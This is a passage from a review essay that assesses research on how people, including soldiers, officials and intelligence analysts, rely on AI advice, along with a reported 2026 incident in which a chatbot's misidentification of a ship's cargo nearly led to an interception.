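The first term covers cases where both people are right, whatever the AI says, and the second covers cases where only one person is right and the AI is also right. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, the total is 0.49 + 0.336, or about 83 per cent. The second person is needed in 38 per cent of cases.

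Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice by reanalysing ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, they formed every possible pair from the people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

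The gain came from the 77 per cent of cases where the AI was right, in which the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with ordinary advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate. The averages for disagreements show how this produced a net gain. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong in about 210. People with ordinary advice switched to the right answer in 34 per cent of these, while the tiebreaker chose it in 71 per cent, a gain of 78 right answers. In about 130 cases, the AI was wrong and the first person right. People with ordinary advice kept their answer in 80 per cent of these, but the tiebreaker backed it in only 47 per cent, a loss of 43 right answers. The net gain is 35 right answers, or 3.5 points, which is reasonably close to the overall estimate.

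So the tree reduces under-reliance but increases the harm from wrong advice. The tiebreaker's accuracy of 47 per cent also shows that people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. If their errors had been independent, tiebreakers would have been as accurate on these cases as on any others.

The next table applies the formula to people who are right 70 per cent of the time. For ordinary advice, it uses the switching rates from the ten datasets.

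| AI's accuracy | Person with ordinary advice | Tree | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73% | 78% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 90% | 78% | 87% | 90% |

When the AI is very accurate, the tree does much better than ordinary advice but worse than the AI alone, because two people can outvote the AI. If people are right 70 per cent of the time, the tree is less accurate than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy passes about 84 per cent. As AI systems improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to use the tree, and the case for it depends more on wanting a person to approve every decision.

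The tree also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and about equally well in two. It did worse in the other three, all from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time and a tiebreaker was therefore little better than a guess. Across the five datasets that allowed the comparison, a strong tiebreaker raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points over ordinary advice, depending on the first person's skill, while a weak one lowered it by 1 to 3 points. An agency using the procedure should therefore save its best analysts for the disputed cases.

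The comparison somewhat favours the tree, which used an average of 1.2 to 1.5 people per case, while ordinary advice used one. A fairer test would give the advised person a colleague for the same share of cases. The tiebreakers in the data also didn't know that they were breaking a tie. In an office, they might hear that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and perhaps which colleague. The first person might also take less care if they knew that others would judge the difficult cases, as people did when they watched for flashes of light in groups. Only a live trial could measure these effects.

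For the cargo ship, the analyst would record her own verdict before anyone opened the AI's paragraph. If the two differed, a colleague who had seen neither would judge the original file. The agency would have to convert estimates such as 30 and 90 per cent into yes or no, and so lose information about how sure each party was. It would also miss any mistake that the analyst and the AI both made, because no colleague would review the file when they agreed.

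### The remedies compared

Comparing effect sizes across these trials doesn't show which remedy works best, because the AI's accuracy ranged from 50 to 92.5 per cent, and a remedy that makes people more sceptical looks better when the advice is often wrong. Most of the trials also tested laypeople on tasks they had just learned. Doctors appear only in some of the tree's datasets, and none of the trials included intelligence analysts, whose training and structured techniques might change how a remedy works.

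| Remedy and source | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Cost | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, click or wait (Buçinca and colleagues) | 27% accurate, up from 8% | About 67% accurate, down from 72% | More complex to use, and up to 30 seconds' delay | 199 online workers |
| Advice on request (Kokje and colleagues) | No significant change | Slightly less accurate | Little | 80 laypeople |
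| Advice on disagreement (Kokje and colleagues) | 62% accurate, down from 72% | 96% accurate, up from 94% | A second decision in about 15% of cases | 86 laypeople |
| Confidence labels (Fregosi and colleagues) | Harmful if confidence was high | Helpful if confidence was high | Needs scores that separate right answers from wrong | 184 members of the public |
| Explanations (Matschak and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Reading time | 200 online participants |
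| Reminders (Vicente and Matute) | Fewer errors in two of three experiments | Little change | One message | 175 students and 441 online participants |
| Hybrid confirmation tree (Berger and colleagues) | 12 points less accurate | 10 points more accurate | A second person in 22–49% of cases | 1,229 people in existing data, including doctors |

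## Experiments and surveys with soldiers, officials and analysts

Soldiers, officials and intelligence analysts might handle AI advice better than students and online workers do, because they know the subject and train to make decisions. But they often work under pressure and seldom learn whether they were right, which might make them handle it worse. How much they should rely on AI also depends partly on how good their judgement is without it.

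### How well officials judge without AI

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four institutions, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College, and in most cohorts over 90 per cent took part. Each participant estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Most participants answered in percentages, but some used the standard verbal terms of American intelligence reports.

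| What officials said | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 10% likely | 32% |
| 90% likely | 57% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

When officials were completely sure, answering 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, and so were men and women, soldiers and civilians, Americans and non-Americans. The 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys did about as badly.

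Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent of officials did worse than 0.25. They did have relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled it out. On the statements they called 90 per cent likely, their average score was 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35. If they had said 57 per cent, it would have been about 0.245. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of officials would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

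Overconfidence of this kind could make people reject good advice. Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that a ship is innocent, but is right only 57 per cent of the time when she is that sure. A system then sounds an alarm that is eight times as likely for a guilty ship as for an innocent one. Starting from odds of 9 to 1, she still thinks the ship is slightly more likely to be innocent (53 per cent). If she had started from 57 per cent, she would put the chance of innocence at only 14 per cent. Her response might look like algorithm aversion even if she weighed the alarm correctly and her only mistake was overconfidence in her first judgement.

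### A tilt towards "true"

The officials were further off when they thought a statement likely than when they thought it unlikely. The gap between their estimates and how often the statements were true was 33 percentage points when they said 90 per cent and 22 points when they said 10 per cent. This difference could have come from the choice of statements, so Friedman wrote some questions in two opposite versions. Half the participants gave the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half gave the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110 per cent on average, and the total exceeded 100 per cent for 244 of the questions.

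People therefore rated each statement about five points too high just because it was the one they were asked about. This bias is roughly enough to explain the uneven gaps. If it is the same at both ends, removing it would leave a gap of 28 points at the top and 27 at the bottom.

The same thing could happen when an AI system proposes an answer, though Friedman did not test this. An analyst given the single hypothesis "the crates contain weapons parts" may find it easier to imagine how it could be true than how it could be false. The effect resembles anchoring, but in Friedman's study the wording of a question was enough to produce it, without any number or recommendation.

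### Two minutes of training

At the start of some surveys, randomly selected officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better if they had been less certain. These officials scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Greater caution accounted for 91 per cent of the improvement.

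This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse on average than someone who answered 50 per cent to everything, having closed only about two-fifths of the gap. They also took the survey immediately after reading about the errors people make in it, so the result does not show whether they would be more careful at work a month later. Friedman recommends repeated surveys to find out.

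The questions may also have exaggerated the overconfidence. If a quiz writer prefers surprising facts, people with good general knowledge will look overconfident because the sensible guess will often be wrong. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found similar results in almost every subset, so a few trick questions are unlikely to explain this. A general preference for surprising facts still could. The forecasts are better evidence on this point because nobody yet knew the answers, and they showed even greater overconfidence.

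Real intelligence assessments take far more time than survey answers, and some are underconfident rather than overconfident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit. A study of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation found overconfidence at first and improvement later, and a third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. Analysts who write for publication within an agency, unlike survey respondents, have colleagues and editors who may push them towards caution.

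Suppose events that an analyst calls 70 per cent likely happen 85 per cent of the time. If a general warning about overconfidence leads her to say 60 per cent next time, her expected Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.19. The warning that helped Friedman's officials would make her forecasts less accurate. Before an agency trains its analysts to adjust their confidence, it therefore needs to compare their past forecasts with outcomes to learn whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

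### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies mostly try to prevent errors with structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures for organising evidence. A 2004 US law required their use, and other countries adopted them too. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. A small table for the cargo ship might look like this.

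| Evidence | Weapons parts | Pumps |
|---|---|---|
| The crates resemble last year's seizure | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The ship made an unplanned stop | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The crates weigh what pumps would weigh | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The table makes the analyst consider more than one explanation and look for evidence against the one she prefers, and both ideas are sensible. Friedman's results on opposite questions give some support to the first, and Friedman recommends spreading probability over several hypotheses instead of judging one at a time.

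But the table can easily give the wrong answer. Two items count against pumps and one against weapons parts, so a simple count favours weapons parts. Suppose each of the first two items is twice as likely if the ship carries weapons parts, while the third, the weight, is ten times as likely if it carries pumps. If the items are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 ÷ 10, or 0.4. At even prior odds, the chance of weapons parts is then 29 per cent. If only one ship in ten on the route carries them, the chance is 4 per cent. The simple count leaves out both the strength of the evidence and the base rate. An analyst can weight the items, but the result then depends on the weights she chooses.

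"Consistent" is also ambiguous. One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the explanation is true, and another that the explanation is likely given the evidence. These two probabilities can be very different. The alarm, for example, sounded for 80 per cent of guilty ships, but only 47 per cent of the ships it sounded for were guilty. A third analyst may just judge whether the evidence resembles what she would expect, which is the representativeness heuristic in a more formal setting. Two people can therefore apply the same procedure to the same evidence and disagree, and the finished table may not show why.

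Agencies adopted these techniques largely because experienced officers found them sensible, and did little to test them. In an online discussion in 2010, Heuer doubted that ACH needed an experiment, arguing that common sense was enough to show that it would generally improve analysis. This argument is weak because ACH is intended to correct the errors of common sense. Heuer also questioned whether a good test was feasible.

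In 2018, Mandel and colleagues reported a test of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Some intelligence analysts were trained in ACH and told to use it on a problem about the probabilities of several hypotheses. Others from the same cohort had no ACH training and used their own methods. The analysts using ACH were more prone to unpacking effects, meaning that their probability for a general category did not match the sum of their probabilities for its parts. For example, an analyst might give a 40 per cent chance that a ship carries military goods, but give 25 per cent for missile parts, 20 for drone parts and 10 for rifles, which add up to 55.

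Arithmetic helped these analysts more, raising their accuracy substantially when the researchers first made each person's probabilities consistent and then averaged them across people. For example, if an analyst gives the only two possibilities, weapons parts and pumps, probabilities of 70 and 45 per cent, the smallest adjustment that makes them add up to 100 is to take 7.5 points off each. The analysts didn't have to learn or do anything new. However, this problem had clear probabilities. ACH may have advantages in open-ended work, where much of the difficulty is thinking of the right explanation, and an agency could test that too.

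### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Experiments on AI advice in security work often use members of the public in place of professionals. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, pictures of aircraft and asked whether they belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for this task because relatively junior personnel would do it, and there is no reason to expect such personnel to see the pictures differently from the public.

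After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was described either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. The experimenters decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

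People changed 23 per cent of their answers. Horowitz and Kahn compared those who received AI advice by their "AI background", an index from 0 to 1 that combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with no background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that people who know nothing about AI are slightly averse to it, those who know a little are prone to automation bias, and those who know a lot rely on it more appropriately.

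The experiment doesn't establish this, because it counted any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The curve shows who was easier to persuade, and people could become easier to persuade without getting worse at telling good advice from bad. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly more than they would by guessing. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser described as extensively tested.

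The fall at the upper end of the curve is also uncertain. The model's formula for the effect of background x on the log-odds of changing an answer is

1.289x − 1.547x²

The modelled rate of changes peaks at a background score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. For most people in the study, the model therefore associates more background with more changes. The 16 per cent figure is for a score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the published summary, the model gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. Simple averages also show a peak, but at a lower score, near the average of 0.22. The curve may therefore be real, but few participants had enough background to show the effect of real expertise. Only 25 of more than 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

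### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time they looked separately at correct and incorrect advice, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide.

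| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The second and third rows differ mostly because they divide by different totals. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 18.2 and 8.3 per cent come from a model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views and knowledge of AI. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only those rounds roughly doubles the simple percentages, to 18 per cent (143 out of 796) and about 8 per cent (20 out of 258). The higher figures are the better measure of over-reliance, because advice can mislead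 people only when it is wrong.

Even these figures include rounds in which people had already given the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them, so wrong advice had no right answer to change. The practice rounds give some idea of how often people started out right. Cadets got 77 per cent of those right and the public 52 per cent. If the same rates applied in the later rounds, wrong advice would have changed about 10 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the public's. The later rounds had a time limit, so the true starting accuracy was probably lower, but the groups would still differ even if the assumed rates were wrong by a fairly large amount.

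Cadets were thus harder to mislead, though it is unclear why. Their greater skill at the task may explain it, since people who can see that an aircraft is friendly have less reason to believe an AI that disagrees. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but that adjustment may not be enough. Skilled people start with more correct answers that they could change, but they are less likely to change them. These two effects could offset each other in the model, so the estimated overall effect of skill could be small even if skill mattered a great deal.

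Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their model provides little evidence that exposure to AI does. Cadets scored much higher on AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25), but this background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for it. The academy also selects its students, and the 45 per cent of invited cadets who volunteered may have been more conscientious than the rest.

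The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly men (72 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of the public) and all studied in the United States, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI, but deciding whether to believe an AI system may well depend on having seen one make mistakes. In the survey questions, cadets on balance disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed, and three years of using chatbots could account for some of that difference.

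### Were the cadets averse to AI?

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, was far more common than automation bias in both groups, at about 45 per cent. Based on the counts, this figure almost certainly includes people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

The AI's advice should have been right in about 796 of the public's 1,592 rounds. If all 718 cases of "aversion" were people who first disagreed with right advice and then rejected it, the public's first answers would have been wrong in at least 90 per cent of those 796 rounds, whereas guessing would have made them wrong in only half. The same calculation for cadets gives 89 per cent (229 out of 258), although they had been wrong in only 23 per cent of practice rounds. The only plausible explanation is that someone who correctly said "friendly", heard the AI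 say "friendly" and kept that answer was counted as averse.

The comparison between 45 and 9 per cent therefore does not show which error is more common, nor do the similar rates for cadets and the public show that they were equally reluctant to accept right advice. More cadets were right at first, so more of their 229 cases were probably harmless agreement. Calculating a corrected rate would require the number of people who were wrong at first and then received right advice. This is hard to work out from the other published figures because the paper gives the overall rate of changing answers as 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for cadets in one place, and as 23 and 14 per cent in another.

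Cadets did respond to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether it was an AI or a person made little difference. This is sensible behaviour, and the younger members of the public showed no such pattern. (In this experiment it gained the cadets nothing, since the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often.)

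The design could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer, and the task never required anyone to notice something the AI had missed. An analyst who relies on a system to choose which of 200 ships to examine is exposed mainly to these errors. A cadet who resists a wrong label might still never look at a ship that the system left out. Kahn and colleagues add that armies could cause errors by ordering staff to trust a system more than it deserves. Soldiers who follow such an order could make the mistake without any bias of their own, so tests of individuals would not predict it. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams.

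### Decisions to shoot

Advice may have less influence when people believe they can see the answer for themselves. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds while controlling a simulated remote weapon. In the clips, a stranger carrying a gun or a harmless object, such as a camera, approached a friendly soldier, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an object-recognition AI would produce, and some of these labels were wrong.

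The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves. The researchers had also told the trainees that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

Ignoring the labels may have been a mistake. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the clearer version of one set of clips, trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a camera. That would mean they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors, so if trainees really gave the labels no weight, they relied too little on the correct ones.

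The experiment was also too small to show that labels have no effect. In another set of clips, a correct label was compared with the average for all label conditions. The 95 per cent interval for its effect on the odds of a right decision ran from a cut of about a quarter to more than a tripling. Trainees were already right in about 95 per cent of those clips, which left little room for improvement. The finding is a reason not to assume that people will follow whatever appears on a screen, but a larger experiment might well find an effect.

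### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports a much larger study, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The researchers built a replica of a real AI system that helps select targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and no support for the widespread fear of automation bias. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. Giving participants more detailed information removed this difference.

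This is good evidence that these personnel did not prefer a machine's recommendation just because it came from a machine. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, which depends on whether the recommendation was right. Suppose officers approve 70 per cent of the strikes colleagues recommend and 50 per cent of those an AI recommends, and they approve mistaken targets as readily as correct ones. They are more cautious with the AI, but they still approve half of its mistakes. Their caution would count as aversion in the strict sense only if the AI were at least as accurate as the colleagues.

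The same problem affects the result about detailed information. More detail made people as willing to approve the AI's strikes as the humans', and according to the abstract, it also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But people may also have become more willing to approve strikes on bad targets, as in the experiments on explanations with laypeople.

The different consequences of the decisions may explain why the Israeli personnel treated AI and human advisers differently while the West Point cadets treated them alike. Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey harms nobody, even within the scenario, but approving a strike with high collateral damage means accepting that civilians will die. People may want a human to share responsibility for that, however accurate the machine is. If so, some of what looks like distrust of the AI's accuracy is a moral preference, and better accuracy figures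 would not remove it.

Shereshevsky calls for caution about a single study and points out a risk that approval rates don't capture. A human process might find a hundred targets in a year, whereas an AI system could produce fifty in a day. Shereshevsky worries that armies will then destroy far more, even if every strike is lawful. More targets could also mean more mistakes, even with a lower approval rate. If officers approved 70 of the hundred targets and one in ten approvals was wrong, they would make seven mistakes a year. If they approved only half of the AI's 18,250 targets a year, with the same error rate, they would make more than 900. They would also have much less time to examine each target.

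### What officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied trust more directly by surveying senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate several invented cases whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology used in a large war. The descriptions varied nine features, such as the technology's precision, how much it did without human control, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to 0–1.

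| Feature | Lower trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Human control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared with humans: 0.68 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust, which fell by 0.31 when deaths rose from the lowest level to the highest, nearly three times the effect of precision. Officers trusted the technology more when it contributed more to the mission and when American or international rules governed it. Whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology made no significant difference. Officers trusted both manually operated and fully autonomous systems less.

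The results fit the Israeli finding that collateral damage makes military personnel wary of AI, and contradict the idea that officers trust any machine their superiors provide. But the ratings measured trust rather than decisions, and some of the features were outcomes that nobody would know in advance. An officer who gives a low rating to a system that killed many civilians may be condemning the result, and might have followed the same system's advice before the strike, when the casualties were unknown.

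Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the scenario described army forces using a new technology in battle, and its features included whether the platform was on the ground, in the air or in space. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. That may be true of human control and regulation, but standards for precision and civilian deaths are hard to apply to a system that advises a general on how an adversary will respond to a threat. Such advice resembles the forecasts in Friedman's survey, whose accuracy may become clear only years later or never, so an officer would have little chance to learn whether the system deserved trust.

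## Interviews and incident reports from security organisations

Interviews and incident reports describe people doing their real jobs, under orders and deadlines, with lives at stake. Such accounts lack a comparison group. After a failure, an investigator can establish that an analyst followed wrong advice from an AI system, but not what she would have concluded without it. The documents are also often secret, so outsiders have to rely on what anonymous sources tell journalists.

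Very many cases could go undetected. According to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 1.5 million Pentagon workers use the AI platform GenAI.mil. If one in a hundred of them wrote one AI-assisted report a month, they would produce 180,000 reports a year. A single known failure would be consistent with an excellent record, but also with thousands of unnoticed errors.

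Famous successes are no more representative. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch, and the officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that Petrov was right and that some people credit him with saving the world. Rejecting the false warning was appropriate reliance, but one case can't show how often an officer should disbelieve such a warning.

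Reports from the field can also conflict with experiments. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that military personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for choosing targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. In the experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, participants were warier of targets from an AI than of targets from human intelligence officers. Both findings may be accurate, since participants in an experiment have no commander waiting for an answer, and the people who talk to journalists may be those most troubled by what they saw.

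### Interviews with British officials

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied how intelligence analysts should tell ministers and senior officials about findings that came partly from AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, which carried it out between June 2023 and January 2024. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. Another 16 senior officials joined an exercise about election security, where they responded to made-up output from a plausible AI classifier.

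The decision-makers wanted strong assurance about a system's performance before acting on its findings. They were generally more confident that AI could identify events than that it could work out causes, and they trusted its findings more when non-AI sources supported them. Both preferences make sense, because an agency can test whether a system recognises missile launchers on photographs with known contents, but it can rarely confirm why a government moved its missiles.

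These findings show what officials say they need, which may differ from what they do on a busy day. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people in the exercise may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The exercise also had no comparison group that received the same assessment without any mention of AI, so it can't show whether AI made officials more or less cautious.

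The study also describes how AI could worsen familiar biases. In its hypothetical example of anchoring, an AI-assisted report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers stay alarmed even after human analysts conclude that the risk is lower. Hughes and colleagues are also concerned that a system that summarises or sorts intelligence may keep returning to familiar material, which they compare to searching the same haystack repeatedly.

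Yet the study argues against avoiding AI. British standards require analysts to cover the evidence comprehensively, and people can't read everything the agencies collect. Checking every output by hand could take all the time the system saves. Analysts must therefore decide which outputs to check, and the study warns that they may not always have better information on the subject than the system provides.

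### How uncertainty disappears between the system and the reader

Intelligence assessments can leave out uncertainty even when no AI is involved. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq found that several key judgements did not properly reflect the limitations of the evidence. In response, Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets standards for analysts. Analysts now use a "Probability Yardstick", which ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability.

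AI can add steps where uncertainty may get lost, especially when one system works on the output of another. Suppose one system translates the cargo ship's manifest, a second identifies the goods from the translation, and a third links the buyer to a weapons programme. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and a mistake at any step makes the conclusion wrong. The conclusion is then right 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), but the third system reports 90 per cent because it doesn't account for errors in its input. The analyst therefore writes "highly likely", which means 80 to 90 per cent on the yardstick, instead of "likely". An editor who has to fit the assessment into one line cuts "highly likely", and the minister reads that the ship is carrying weapons parts.

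Hughes and colleagues recommend official guidance on when analysts should tell decision-makers that AI contributed, with standard terms for describing AI's limitations. They also suggest writing assessments in plain language, with technical details available on request, and offering expert briefings just before decisions that depend heavily on AI.

A rule about when to mention AI would be hard to write. If it covered every report that used AI for translation or transcription, most reports might carry the notice, and readers would probably start to ignore it. Identifying the claims that depend on AI alone would be more useful.

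The study also proposes briefing decision-makers on the basics of AI to build their trust. More trust would be a mistake if the systems didn't deserve it, so the proposal depends on another recommendation, a formal programme to accredit AI systems. Accreditation would have to be repeated because machine-learning models can become less accurate over time, as 91 per cent did in research that Hughes and colleagues cite.

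In the United States, more recent official policy has emphasised speed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards.

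### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an incident from spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

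Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives CNN's account of how the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, used AI. The analyst entered intelligence about the cargo manifest into the chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

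CNN's four sources did not all confirm every detail. The table uses the passages of the CNN article that appear in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). For what remains unknown, it uses Ynet and Keating.

| Detail | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
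| Military planes were in the air | Two of the four |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was carrying | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | Unknown |
| Exactly how the analyst used it to reach the conclusion | Unknown |
| How officials discovered the error | Unknown |

The first "unknown" matters because people outside the government can't judge how bad the mistake was without knowing what the cargo was. Mistaking ordinary pumps for nuclear components would be a different error from mistaking restricted machine parts for them. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately comment.

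Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. CNN reported that a special operations analyst had written the report and that officials found out AI had generated it. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the analyst found this out. Anyone who read only the Jerusalem Post's version might conclude that the analyst had caught the mistake, and draw a different lesson about reliance on AI.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. The senators also criticised the government for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI use in national security. They want standards that ensure no intelligence report contains an AI-generated error, but no standard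 could guarantee that, and analysts without AI make errors too. Their request that investigators look for other serious failures is more useful because it could uncover cases that never reached the press, though it would still leave out successful uses of AI.

### Was it automation bias?

Keating writes that the incident "would appear to be a textbook example" of automation bias. Part of this is well supported, because if the sources are right, the analyst passed on the chatbot's mistake, which is a commission error and a case of over-reliance. But automation bias is only one possible explanation for such an error, and the published accounts don't establish that it caused this one.

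The analyst may have suspected the ship from the start and would have written the same report without AI. Or the analyst may have checked the manifest and found it ambiguous, since many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. If the chatbot had been right about dozens of earlier manifests, trusting it again was not obviously unreasonable.

Base-rate neglect is another possibility. Very few ships carry nuclear components, so even an accurate chatbot could flag mostly innocent cargoes. An analyst who carefully checks the chatbot's reading of the manifest could still report a strong case because they forgot how rare such cargoes are.

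The chatbot's log, the manifest and any notes the analyst made beforehand would help distinguish between these explanations. An inspector general may be able to obtain them.

Automation bias is an even weaker explanation for the people who prepared the boarding. They apparently learned that AI was involved only when they examined the report, so they can't have knowingly deferred to a machine. They trusted a colleague's report in a format that, as Ynet notes, military decision-makers usually treat as reliable. Trusting such reports is a group heuristic, and normally a sensible one. Formatting a report properly used to take a trained person some effort, so the format was weak evidence of care. Once AI can do the formatting in seconds, the format is hardly evidence at all. The second use of AI may therefore have done as much damage as the first.

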